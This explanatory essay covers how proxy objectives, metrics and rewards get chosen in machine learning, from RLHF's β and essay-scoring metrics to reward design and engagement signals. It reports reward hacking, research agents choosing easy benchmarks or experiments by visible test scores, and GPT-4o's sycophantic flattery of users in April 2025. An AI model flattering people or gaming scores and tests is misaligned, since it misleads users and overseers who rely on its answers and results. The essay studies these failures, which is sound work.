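Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of replies, then trains the language model to maximize that reward minus a penalty for its distance from the starting model. The distance is measured by KL divergence, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) combines both steps in a single binary classification loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes DPO as "dramatically simpler to implement" than RLHF and more stable. Both methods use people's choices as the proxy for a good reply. Each comparison records which reply was preferred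 but not why, so a dangerous medical error and a clumsy sentence count the same if each gets a reply rejected.

The weight β is part of the training objective, though papers list it next to technical settings like batch size. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the formula for the model that would maximize this objective exactly. Suppose people prefer a flattering reply to a plain one 60% of the time, and the starting model is equally likely to give either. Under that formula, the ideal model would give the flattering reply (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β) times as often as the plain one, which is about 58 times as often if β is 0.1 and over 3,300 times as often if β is 0.05. Real training normally stops well short of this, but the example shows how β can turn a mild preference into a near-certainty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical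 range for RLHF and warns that too low a value leads to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what people wanted.

Researchers often reuse an existing value for this weight, β. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) reports a minimal search over settings and uses mostly "standard and readily available" ones, with β set to 0.05. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) builds its method on the DPO code in TRL, an open-source library for training language models, and takes several weights from earlier papers.

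An appendix to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how the researchers chose β, the weight that keeps a model close to its starting point. They used 0.05 for their smaller models because they lacked the computing power for a thorough search. A later test showed that 0.03 scored better, but they had already finished the main experiments, so they kept 0.05. They also noted that they had not tuned β for their own method, so tuning it only for the standard method would have made the comparison less even. Limited computing power and the order of the work therefore helped determine part of a training objective. The inherited value was not necessarily less safe, since a higher β keeps a model closer to its starting point.

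### The metric a field expects

Defaults can also come from a research field. Guerdan and colleagues studied a team whose tool scored essays from 1 to 6. The team adopted the most prominent metric in earlier research, Quadratic Weighted Kappa (QWK), and the resulting model almost never gave a 6. Some students wrote 30 to 60 attempts at an essay to try to get one. The team eventually changed to a metric that balanced accuracy against giving students some chance of a 6.

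QWK measures agreement between predicted and human scores. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. *DSBench* (2024), a benchmark of data-science tasks, includes the formula from an essay-scoring contest on the website Kaggle. In simplified form, it is

QWK = 1 − (average squared miss) / (average squared miss expected by chance)

Squared error counts a two-point miss four times as much as a one-point miss. Suppose a model gives an essay a 50% chance of deserving a 6, 30% of a 5 and 20% of a 4. The average squared error is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.1 for predicting 6, but only 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7 for predicting 5. The model therefore does better by predicting 5, even though 6 is the most likely score. To minimize squared error, it should predict 6 only when the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, is above 5.5. Since 6 is the maximum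 score, any chance of a lower score reduces that average.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) also hardly changes when a model never gives the rare top score. For example, a set of 1,000 essays might include 20 that deserve a 1, 130 a 2, 350 a 3, 350 a 4, 130 a 5 and 20 a 6. A model that scores 980 of them correctly but gives all 20 of the best essays a 5 has a QWK of 0.99.

However, the metric doesn't reward giving everyone a middling score. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021) notes that giving every essay the most common score can produce an accuracy of 60% or more but a kappa of 0. The chance term in the formula grows as predictions spread out, which partly offsets the pull towards the middle. QWK alone may therefore not explain the missing 6s, and another likely cause is that training data contain few top essays. Plasencia-Calaña (2025), in *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring*, found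 that the model with the best QWK was poor at assigning scores of 1, 2, 5 and 6, and points to the clustering of scores around the mean in such datasets. As a result, strong students can lose motivation or, in an extreme case, unfairly fail a test.

QWK has been the standard metric for automated essay scoring for more than two decades despite repeated criticism, according to Albatarni and Elsayed's *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*. The paper shows that QWK can mislead when some scores are much rarer than others. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) warns that QWK's squared penalty may not reflect what a marking scheme means, but still uses QWK as its main measure, alongside two others. Lack of knowledge can't explain that choice, and a paper that dropped QWK altogether would be hard to compare with earlier work.

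### How often people leave defaults alone

The broadest count comes from *Exploring Hyperparameter Usage and Tuning in Machine Learning Research* (Simon, Kolyada and colleagues, 2023), which covers 2,000 code repositories using scikit-learn, TensorFlow or PyTorch, and their accompanying research papers. Researchers left most of the available hyperparameters untouched and set the rest to constant values. The tuning reported in the papers also differed considerably from what the code contained.

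Mahmoudi, Moha and colleagues (2025) scanned 890 ML systems for *Beyond Local Patterns*, using a program that looks for questionable coding patterns. In 315 of the systems, about 35%, the program found at least one call to an ML method that didn't state its hyperparameters. They treat these calls as candidates for review rather than as defects.

Developers who use LLMs made by other companies also rely on defaults. Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Code Smells*, scanned 692 open-source projects that send requests to such models. In 44% of them, at least one request left the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, to the provider's default. In a hand-checked sample, about 79% of the scanner's temperature warnings were correct, and it missed 31% of the real cases. Some of the warnings were false because the developers had set the temperature in another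 file. In 55% of projects, the code named a model without fixing its version. The provider can then replace the model behind that name, so a team's earlier test results may no longer describe the product its customers use.

One reason practitioners rely on defaults is that searching for better values takes a lot of computing, according to *Rethinking Default Values* (2020). The paper also notes that different tools can have different defaults for the same algorithm, so a model's settings may depend on which library the team happened to install.

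These studies mostly concern hyperparameters, few of which affect what a model is for. The maximum depth of a decision tree, for instance, affects how well the model fits its target but doesn't change the target. The same libraries set default losses, metrics and thresholds in the same way, so it is reasonable to suspect that people leave those alone too, but this is an inference. People may pay more attention to a metric than to an obscure training setting, if only because they have to name it when they report results. An untouched setting also doesn't prove neglect, since someone may have considered the default and kept it.

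A poor default objective is harder to correct than a poor default hyperparameter. A badly chosen tree depth lowers the score, so a search for better settings can find and fix it. The same search can't reveal a badly chosen metric because it uses that metric to compare settings, so more tuning only fits the model more closely to the wrong measure.

### Do defaults change what people choose?

Psychologists and economists have studied defaults as a type of nudge, a change in how options are presented that leaves all of them available. A meta-analysis that pooled more than 200 studies of nudges found an average effect of d = 0.43, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.43 standard deviations. But studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, which inflates such averages.

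In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data. After they corrected for publication bias, the average effect fell to 0.04. For "structure" nudges, the category that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and the evidence for any effect was inconclusive. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate for structure nudges was 0.23, and the data favoured an effect over no effect by about three to one.

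Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to the same data and got overall averages of −0.01 to 0.08. But they name defaults as one of the few exceptions to their scepticism, citing an earlier meta-analysis of defaults alone. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) found d = 0.58 for defaults from 14 estimates, with a wide range of 0.17 to 1.00. It groups defaults with other nudges that work by changing how much effort a choice takes, which is close to what convenience means for an engineer.

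Defaults probably influence people, but the size of the effect is uncertain and seems to depend heavily on the setting. None of these analyses tests whether ML engineers keep a default loss or metric. The effect could be weaker for engineers, because they know more about their options than most shoppers do and their employers may check the results. But they also face hundreds of settings at once, which could make it stronger. Randomly assigning teams libraries that differ only in their default metric would help settle this.

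### When the default is the right choice

Keeping the default is often sensible for hyperparameters. *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Weerts, Müller and Vanschoren, 2020) used 59 datasets to measure how much performance a model loses when one hyperparameter stays at its default. For some hyperparameters, the default was no worse than tuning, within a set margin, and it sometimes beat a short search. *High Per Parameter* (2022) compared 26 algorithms on 250 datasets and found that many gained little from tuning on average, though defaults did badly on some datasets. In *Default Hyperparameter Configuration* (2023), mlr-org, which develops the R library mlr3, recommends running the default first to see whether tuning is worthwhile.

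All these comparisons evaluate settings by predictive performance, so they cannot show that the usual performance metric is the right one. Standard metrics are still useful for comparing systems, because if every essay-scoring paper invented its own metric, nobody could tell which system was better. Someone also has to write, test and maintain a custom loss, while many people have already used and checked the standard ones. A mistake in a custom loss may go unnoticed because the training program still runs.

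A shared metric does not guarantee a fair comparison, because a new method can look better than it is if the method it is compared with has not been tuned. For example, LoRA adapts a language model by training a small number of added values, and researchers have proposed many improvements to it. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) concludes that the original may be good enough with a tuned learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each training step.

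A team can often keep the standard metric for comparison and use another to choose its model. The essay-scoring team could have kept reporting QWK and also required its model to give a 6 to a reasonable share of the best essays. Keeping the 0.5 threshold is harder to justify, because researchers can compare models by AU-ROC without it and changing it requires no retraining. To choose a new threshold, the team does have to agree on how many false alarms one missed case is worth.

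## Trial and error against a visible score

Few teams settle on a target, metric or reward at the first attempt. They try one, train a model, look at the score, change something and try again. With a small dataset and a simple model, each round can take less than a minute. The score shows how well the model does on the objective they are trying. Checking whether that objective fits the construct takes longer, because someone has to think about it or gather outside evidence.

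Repeating the loop many times can produce a score that is partly luck, which statisticians call overfitting. Suppose a team tries five equally good options, and random error shifts each score by about one point (one standard deviation). On average, the highest-scoring of the five will look 1.2 points better than it is, and with 100 options the gap grows to 2.5 points. Testing on fresh data exposes this kind of luck, but not whether the score measures the wrong thing.

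The loop also pulls people towards whatever the score shows, even if they reason carefully. Suppose an engineer cares equally about a target's performance and its relevance, meaning its fit with the construct. Target A seems 10 points more relevant than target B, and B performs 6 points better. A looks like the better choice. But the performance figures are precise, and the engineer's impressions of relevance are rough. If V_true is how much relevance really varies between targets and V_error is how much the impressions vary through error, the best estimate of A's lead is

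apparent lead × V_true / (V_true + V_error)

If the two variances are equal, A's lead shrinks from 10 points to 5, and B wins. The engineer still values relevance as much as before, but has less reliable information about it. This is only an illustration, and real people may weight the visible number more or less heavily than the formula does.

### Choosing among 55 targets

In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) tested this pull in a controlled experiment with 48 science and engineering students. All had completed at least one course or tutorial in machine learning, and 33 had applied it to a real problem. Each participant played a data scientist in a university's student affairs office during the pandemic. In one task, the office wanted to find students with mental health problems and offer them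 therapy. In the other, it wanted to find students whose academic performance had dropped and offer them tutoring.

Each task came with ten yes-or-no outcomes from a student survey. For the mental health task, they ranged from "frequently feel worried about mental health" to "frequently washing hands". Participants could use one outcome as the target or join two with "or", which gave 10 single targets and 45 pairs. They had up to 15 minutes per task. The software trained a model on any target they picked and quickly showed the result.

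Participants saw the model's sensitivity (recall), the share of students with the target outcome whom the model identifies. Sensitivity is easy to understand but awkward for comparing targets, because each target describes a different group of students. A model that identifies 75% of frequent hand-washers has a sensitivity of 0.75 but may still miss most of the students who need therapy. Sensitivity also ignores false alarms, so a model that flags every student scores a perfect 1.

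The researchers scored a target's relevance by how similar its description was to a description of the goal. They measured similarity with a language model that turns text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. To check the scores, four other students judged which target was more relevant in each of 30 pairs per task. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.44 between the students and the software for mental health and 0.64 for academic performance. Among the students themselves it was 0.45 and 0.49, respectively, so the software's choices matched the students' about as well as the students' choices matched each other.

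The experiment compared four versions of the interface. One had no recommendations, so participants built targets themselves and saw only how each model performed. Another ranked all 55 targets by performance. A third ranked them by relevance and showed a target's performance and relevance when a participant opened it. The last showed performance and relevance side by side and gave the most stars to targets that no other target beat on both. Each participant used two versions, one per task, so 24 people used each version.

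The table gives the differences between the targets people finally chose, in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*, a version of *d* corrected for small samples).

| Comparison | Relevance of chosen target | Sensitivity of its model |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations, compared with ranking by relevance | 1.14 lower | higher (no effect size given) |
| No recommendations, compared with showing both | 1.16 lower | 0.84 higher |
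| Ranking by performance, compared with ranking by relevance | 1.33 lower | 0.84 higher |
| Ranking by performance, compared with showing both | 1.34 lower | 1.13 higher |

These effects are large. Participants who saw only performance chose less relevant targets, whether or not the software recommended targets. Showing relevance countered this but reduced sensitivity somewhat.

Without recommendations, participants on average started with highly relevant targets and gradually moved to more sensitive ones. Those with the relevance ranking moved in the same direction but stopped sooner. Those with the performance ranking started with high-scoring targets and looked for more relevant ones close to where they began.

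Participants didn't seem to notice the difference. On average, they rated their final choice "moderately relevant" with every version, and their satisfaction and confidence were about the same across versions. One participant changed targets after seeing that other targets had higher sensitivity, then decided "there's a reason that this could be relevant". If people find reasons for a target after seeing its score, asking them to justify their choice may not reveal the drift.

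### How far the experiment reaches

It isn't clear that the participants chose badly. Guo and colleagues deliberately didn't tell them how to weigh relevance against sensitivity, because there is no standard answer. Giving up some relevance can be the right decision. In their example, doctors would ideally like 12 hours' warning of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but a model may predict it much more reliably three or six hours ahead and so be more useful. The result is worrying because the display changed how much relevance people gave up, even though the goal and the data stayed the same.

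The researchers also chose outcomes for which relevance and performance conflicted. For the academic task, they reused the mental health data under new names and gave the most relevant name to the outcome that was hardest to predict. The same trial and error would do no harm in a project where the most relevant target is also easy to predict.

The same software produced the relevance scores that participants saw and those used in the main analysis, so participants who tried to raise the number on the screen would seem to have chosen better targets even if the number meant little. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with relevance scores based on the participants' own judgements. The gaps between the performance ranking and the two versions that showed relevance shrank to about 0.8 standard deviations but remained significant. The gap between showing no recommendations and showing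 both figures was 0.75 and narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.066). The evidence that people drift without any recommendations is therefore weaker than it appears in the table.

Guo and colleagues conclude that fast iteration amplifies the bias towards performance. That is plausible, but all four versions of the experiment gave fast feedback. Testing the claim would require making some participants wait, say, an hour for each score. The experiment didn't vary time pressure either. People took an average of 402 seconds without recommendations and 286 seconds with both figures, well below the 15-minute limit, so the drift towards performance doesn't seem to depend on a deadline.

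Students may also be easier to sway than professionals. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that domain experts might rely less on performance figures because they have a clearer idea of what makes a model useful. But Guerdan and colleagues' interviews suggest that experience doesn't fully prevent this reliance. The practising data scientists they interviewed also set firm cut-offs for AU-ROC and were more flexible about validity.

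### Rewards that look right one step at a time

Trial and error can go wrong in another way in reinforcement learning, because a reward affects behaviour over many steps. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. The researchers then watched 30 people design a reward. They call these participants experts, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning, but most were doctoral students and seven were undergraduates.

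The participants worked on a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and walls block some routes. At each step it can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the last step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The goal is to be fed for as many of the game's 200 steps as possible.

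Participants had an hour to pick a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of the agent being hungry or fed and thirsty or not. A natural approach is to score each state by how good it seems. Being hungry and thirsty is worst, so it gets 0. Being hungry but not thirsty gets 0.9, because the agent is ready to eat. Being fed is best and gets 1.

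To see what this reward encourages, compare two ways of behaving. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is always hungry but (in this simplified version) never thirsty, so it earns 0.9 per step. An agent that eats will stay at the food for 10 steps on average before it gets thirsty. If the water is *k* steps away, it then walks *k* steps hungry and thirsty, drinks for one step, and walks *k* steps back, hungry but not thirsty. If *r* is the reward for being hungry but not thirsty, its average reward per step is

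(10 × 1 + *k* × 0 + (*k* + 1) × *r*) / (2*k* + 11)

With *r* = 0.9 and *k* = 3, this is 13.6 / 17 = 0.80, which is less than the 0.9 for staying at the water, so an agent that learns this reward perfectly will never eat. The table shows results for other values of *r* and for the shortest and longest routes in the smaller of the study's two grids.

| Reward for "hungry but not thirsty" | Stay at the water | Eat, water 3 steps away | Eat, water 9 steps away |
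|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

A reward of 0.6 works if the food and water are close together but fails if they are far apart. The calculation leaves out the chance of getting thirsty on the way back to the food, and that chance makes eating even less attractive.

The participants' rewards failed in much the same way. 83% of the submitted rewards favoured the right behaviour when food and water were as close together as possible, but only 47% did when they were as far apart as possible, so 53% of participants had written a reward that failed to encode the task. One submitted reward gave 1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it was only hungry or only thirsty, and −0.05 when it was both. One of the ten fed steps earns 0.5 instead of 1, because the agent has just become thirsty. Eating therefore earns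 (9.5 − 0.15 + 2) / 17 = 0.67 per step at the short distance and (9.5 − 0.45 + 5) / 29 = 0.48 at the long one, compared with 0.5 for staying at the water. During the session, this participant had noticed that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent at the water.

The main cause seems to have been how people thought about rewards. In the transcripts, 83% of participants ranked the states by how good they were, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Trial and error could have revealed the mistake, but the game put the food and water in new corners each time a participant trained an agent. Participants tried about four different rewards on average, so some may never have seen the hardest layout.

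Convenience doesn't explain these results well. The safest reward, 1 when the agent is fed and 0 otherwise, was also the easiest to write. All the available algorithms could learn from it, yet 97% of participants added extra rewards or penalties. Practitioners often do this to help an agent learn faster, a practice called reward shaping. In a one-hour session, participants may have wanted to see progress sooner, though habit could explain their choice just as well.

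### A reward that suits one algorithm

Booth and colleagues also found that 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfitted their reward to their choice of algorithm or settings. The 22 were the participants who had tried more than one reward and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts. The researchers trained new agents on every reward these people had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a participant as overfitting if a discarded reward clearly beat the submitted one with at least one of the algorithms. With one algorithm, a reward that one participant discarded kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per game, while the reward they submitted kept it fed for only 0.2 steps.

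That test is fairly easy to fail. A discarded reward only had to beat the one the participant chose by four fed steps per 200-step game, with any one of the three algorithms. A participant could therefore have picked the best reward for their own algorithm and still count as overfitting. Such overfitting would matter to a researcher who wants to use the reward to compare algorithms, but less to a team that plans to use only one.

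The researchers' own simulations give stronger evidence that a reward's score depends on the set-up. They tested 5,196 rewards with one algorithm under different settings and ranked them by how long the agent stayed fed. A reward's rank under one setting barely predicted its rank under another, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 0 means unrelated rankings and 1 means identical ones. An engineer who tries rewards with a single algorithm and fixed settings may therefore learn more about that combination than about the reward.

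The study had no comparison group that designed rewards without trial and error, so it can't show how many of the bad rewards were caused by trial and error. It also covered only one simple game. But the participants were trying to raise the right score, the number of steps on which the agent was fed, and many still ended up with a bad reward.

### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Published research on self-driving cars contains similar mistakes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that trained driving systems by reinforcement learning, and studied ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the total reward for an imaginary trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and for one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total.

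Knox's 2024 lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, show how easily a reward can favor crashing over staying parked. In one example, a car earns +1 for each of four steps of progress and −1 for crashing, for a total of +3, while a parked car earns 0. One real reward function subtracted 10 points for a collision and gave up to 1 point per step for speed, so ten steps at top speed made up for a crash.

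The other two reward functions penalized a crash enough to rank it below staying parked, but Knox and colleagues had a stricter test for them. They asked how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better option. Suppose a successful trip earns 10, a crash −50 and staying parked 0. If *p* is the share of trips that succeed, driving and parking are equally good when

10*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 0

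This gives *p* = 5/6, so the reward favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that threshold is one crash every 55 km. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions favoured driving with a crash rate about 2,000 times the researchers' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans.

All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their reward had used trial and error. This may have contributed to the weak penalties, though the review doesn't show that it did. If the penalty for crashing is high, a car that still drives badly may learn not to move at all, and an engineer who sees this is likely to lower the penalty until the car moves. The lower penalty then stays in the reward after the car has learned to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a car that already drives reasonably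 well, or gradually raising the penalty to its proper level during training.

In fairness, these teams were doing research, and one worked on a racing video game. Trial and error also has benefits. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, such as cars that circle forever to collect points for progress, and think this is probably because designers had noticed and fixed them. They also approve of changing a reward when the designer learns something new from an agent's behaviour about what the task should measure. By that standard, the vet's changes to the definition of diabetes in dogs were sound, but the switch from heart to kidney outcomes was not.

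Knox and colleagues offer eight checks for reward functions, including the comparison of a crash with a parked car. The later slides turn some of them into a design procedure. The designer lists the outcomes that matter, gives them weights, and adjusts the weights until the reward ranks outcomes, and gambles between them, as people would. Any extra rewards to speed up learning go in a separate function. This is still trial and error, but the designer compares the reward with human judgements instead of with an agent's score. Knox says the field has no established best practices yet, and lists validating some as future work. The crash comparison takes only a few lines of arithmetic and no training.

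### When a coding agent runs the loop

A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, can go through many more rounds of trial and error than a person. Usually a person sets the objective by supplying a metric, and the agent writes code, runs it, reads the result and tries again. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) defines the agent's task as finding the code that maximizes a metric on a dataset, given instructions. This leaves people more time to think about the metric. It also lets them see scores for many more candidate targets in an afternoon, but judging whether each target is relevant is no faster than before.

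More rounds also mean more overfitting. In an experiment for *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to evaluate AI models that operate computers using only 32 of a benchmark's 107 tasks. It had to choose the tasks and use them to predict a model's score on the full set. The agent had results from six models and saw its prediction error only on those. Over 34 candidate methods, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model, which the agent never saw, went from 3.90 to 4.00.

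Some systems do leave part of the choice to AI. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes, so that the systems couldn't know it from their training data, and made 20 benchmarks of increasing difficulty. Each system had to pick four. It could see the best previous score on each benchmark, which was higher for the easier ones, but it couldn't see the difficulty.

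With those scores visible, 47% of The AI Scientist v2's picks came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. When the researchers removed the scores, the share fell to 18%, close to the 20% expected by chance. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy benchmarks, but in 82% of the runs where it made a selection, it took the first four on the list.

Agent Laboratory's choice of metric also depended on which one was described first. Luo and colleagues gave it two equally valid metrics, one giving more weight to sequences with many shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. When the shape metric came first, Agent Laboratory used only that one in all 20 runs. When the colour metric came first, it used both in 17 of 20. The AI Scientist v2 sometimes used neither and reported another metric, such as an F1 score. The researchers found no sign that either system chose metrics to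 make its results look better.

The systems were less careful in choosing which experiments to report. Researchers normally save the test data for a final check, but both systems could see test results while choosing. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments and swapped the test results, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that experiment before the swap, but picked it 49% of the time afterward. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

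These percentages are probably out of date, since the systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier and today's agents are far more capable. The experiment also used an artificial puzzle in which neither metric was better, so an arbitrary choice did no harm. But visible scores affected The AI Scientist v2 in a way that resembles what Guo and colleagues found in students, and no one can rule out the same effect in newer models without a similar test.

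Current agents also make choices about measurement, and these affect their results. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents running on Anthropic's Claude models tested the same six hypotheses on the same stock-market data. A single choice per hypothesis, often which measure to use, explained up to 95% of the variation in their results. In one case, the agents agreed on the kind of measure but calculated it in two ways. The typical estimate was a rise of 1.6% a year with one calculation and a fall of 0.6% with the other. Human researchers also use most of the agents' options, but the agents never proposed some of the options that people had. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), methodological decisions explained 22% of the variation in estimates within each run of OpenAI's Codex, but only 1% for Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code's verdict on the hypothesis still depended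 closely on those decisions.

Agents in these two studies had no score to raise, so the results show that they interpret vague terms differently, but not that scores lead them to choose bad measures. *CaLLM* (2026) comes closer to automating the choice of metric. When a task arrives without one, a language model reads the instructions and picks one of four metrics. If its answer isn't a recognizable option, the system uses accuracy, which is again the default. The model chooses before any training, so a score can't influence the choice.

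No study from 2026 seems to have given coding agents the problem that Guo and colleagues gave their students, with a loosely defined goal, a table of possible targets and a score after every attempt. Such a study would be fairly easy to run, because the 55 targets already exist and an agent can repeat the task hundreds of times. Researchers could also vary conditions that are hard to vary with people, such as how long each score takes to arrive. Agents can also keep a complete record of the targets they reject. When Luo and colleagues used an AI model to look for faults in automated research projects, it was right 51% of the time with only the finished paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

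## Clicks, return visits and thumbs-up as training signals

Once a product has users, its servers record what people click, how long they stay, whether they come back the next day and, if there is a button for it, which answers they liked. A team can use these records to train a model or judge a new version without hiring anyone or asking users for anything extra.

The records also accumulate fast. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one user in a hundred rated one answer a week, there would be 5 million ratings a week. A hundred specialists, each judging 50 answers per working day, would need almost four years to produce that many. These rates are invented, but the gap would be large with any plausible rates.

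Long-term benefit takes much longer to measure. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied how ChatGPT affected its users' emotional well-being. They analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). A month is a long time compared with the gaps between OpenAI's updates. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, or roughly one every ten weeks.

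Logged behaviour is also closely tied to revenue, since OpenAI needs more people to use ChatGPT and pay for it. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 the company hired a measurement firm to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use. Some colleagues did not see why usage mattered, because until then they had cared about whether a demonstration impressed people. By April 2025, the rate of daily or weekly return visits had become an important measure.

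### Earlier lessons from search and social media

Search engines and social networks had problems with such measures long before chatbots did. In a 2012 paper on puzzling results from online experiments, Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft described a bug that made Bing show some users very poor search results. Two of Bing's main measures improved. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and clicked on more ads.

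Kohavi and colleagues explained the puzzle by splitting the number of queries into parts:

queries per user = sessions per user × queries per session

A good search engine answers people in fewer queries per session and gives them a reason to come back for more sessions. Suppose someone makes 20 queries a month, in ten sessions of two queries each. A bug then forces them to make three queries per session, and they get annoyed and drop two sessions. They now make 24 queries, so the total has gone up even though the search engine has got worse on both measures. Kohavi and colleagues recommended judging changes by sessions per user, so the lesson from Bing was partly that return visits are a better measure than raw activity.

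YouTube switched its recommendations from views to watch time in 2012. A view counts even if a misleading title drew the click and the viewer left at once. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, wrote in a 2021 company blog post that views immediately fell by 20% and that the company accepted the loss. But people can watch something for an hour and regret it, so YouTube later asked viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counted watch time as "valued" only if the video got four or five stars. Most viewers don't fill in surveys, so a model predicts what they would have answered. Guerdan and colleagues call this strategy bridging, though here it uses star ratings instead of reading-test scores.

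In 2018, Facebook began to favour posts that produced "meaningful social interactions", a change meant to improve users' well-being. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2021 that a like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30. Under that system, a furious argument could score as well as a warm conversation, and Facebook's own researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage. Although the company was now trying to measure something different, it still built its proxy from events it already logged.

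Facebook could have dropped at least one of those events without losing much user activity. It set the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero in 2020. Its data scientists then found that people saw less misinformation and less disturbing content but were just as active as before, according to a 2021 report by Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus in the Washington Post.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

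OpenAI made each GPT-4o update by training an existing model further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In the second stage, OpenAI scored each answer by combining several reward signals, each with its own weight. The signals measured, among other things, whether the answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users liked it.

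OpenAI's engineers tested many small changes separately, then combined the promising ones into a single model. The candidates for April included better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations) and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had a sensible reason to want this signal, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

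The company picked the handful of versions that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety and A/B tested them on some of its users. The standout was a version known internally as HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and usage. It was a weaker check than it looked because thumbs ratings had also become part of the training objective, and a model trained to please users will tend to do well on a test of whether users are pleased. The test could still have revealed a model that pleased nobody, but it was a poor way to detect one that pleased users in ways that harmed them.

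Before each launch, OpenAI also ran a check that didn't rely on users' reactions. Experienced staff talked to the new model at length, in what the company called a "vibe check". Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off. According to the Times, the model was too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user in over-the-top language. AI researchers call this sycophancy, the habit of seeking a person's approval at the expense of accuracy or the person's interests.

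Nobody could back up the testers' unease with a number, because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made that work part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Other tests, such as those for deception, mainly tracked overall progress. A sycophancy test was feasible, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

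OpenAI describes the launch decision as a choice between good test results and "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched because the users who had tried the model liked it. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about the model's absurd flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

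By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future releases.

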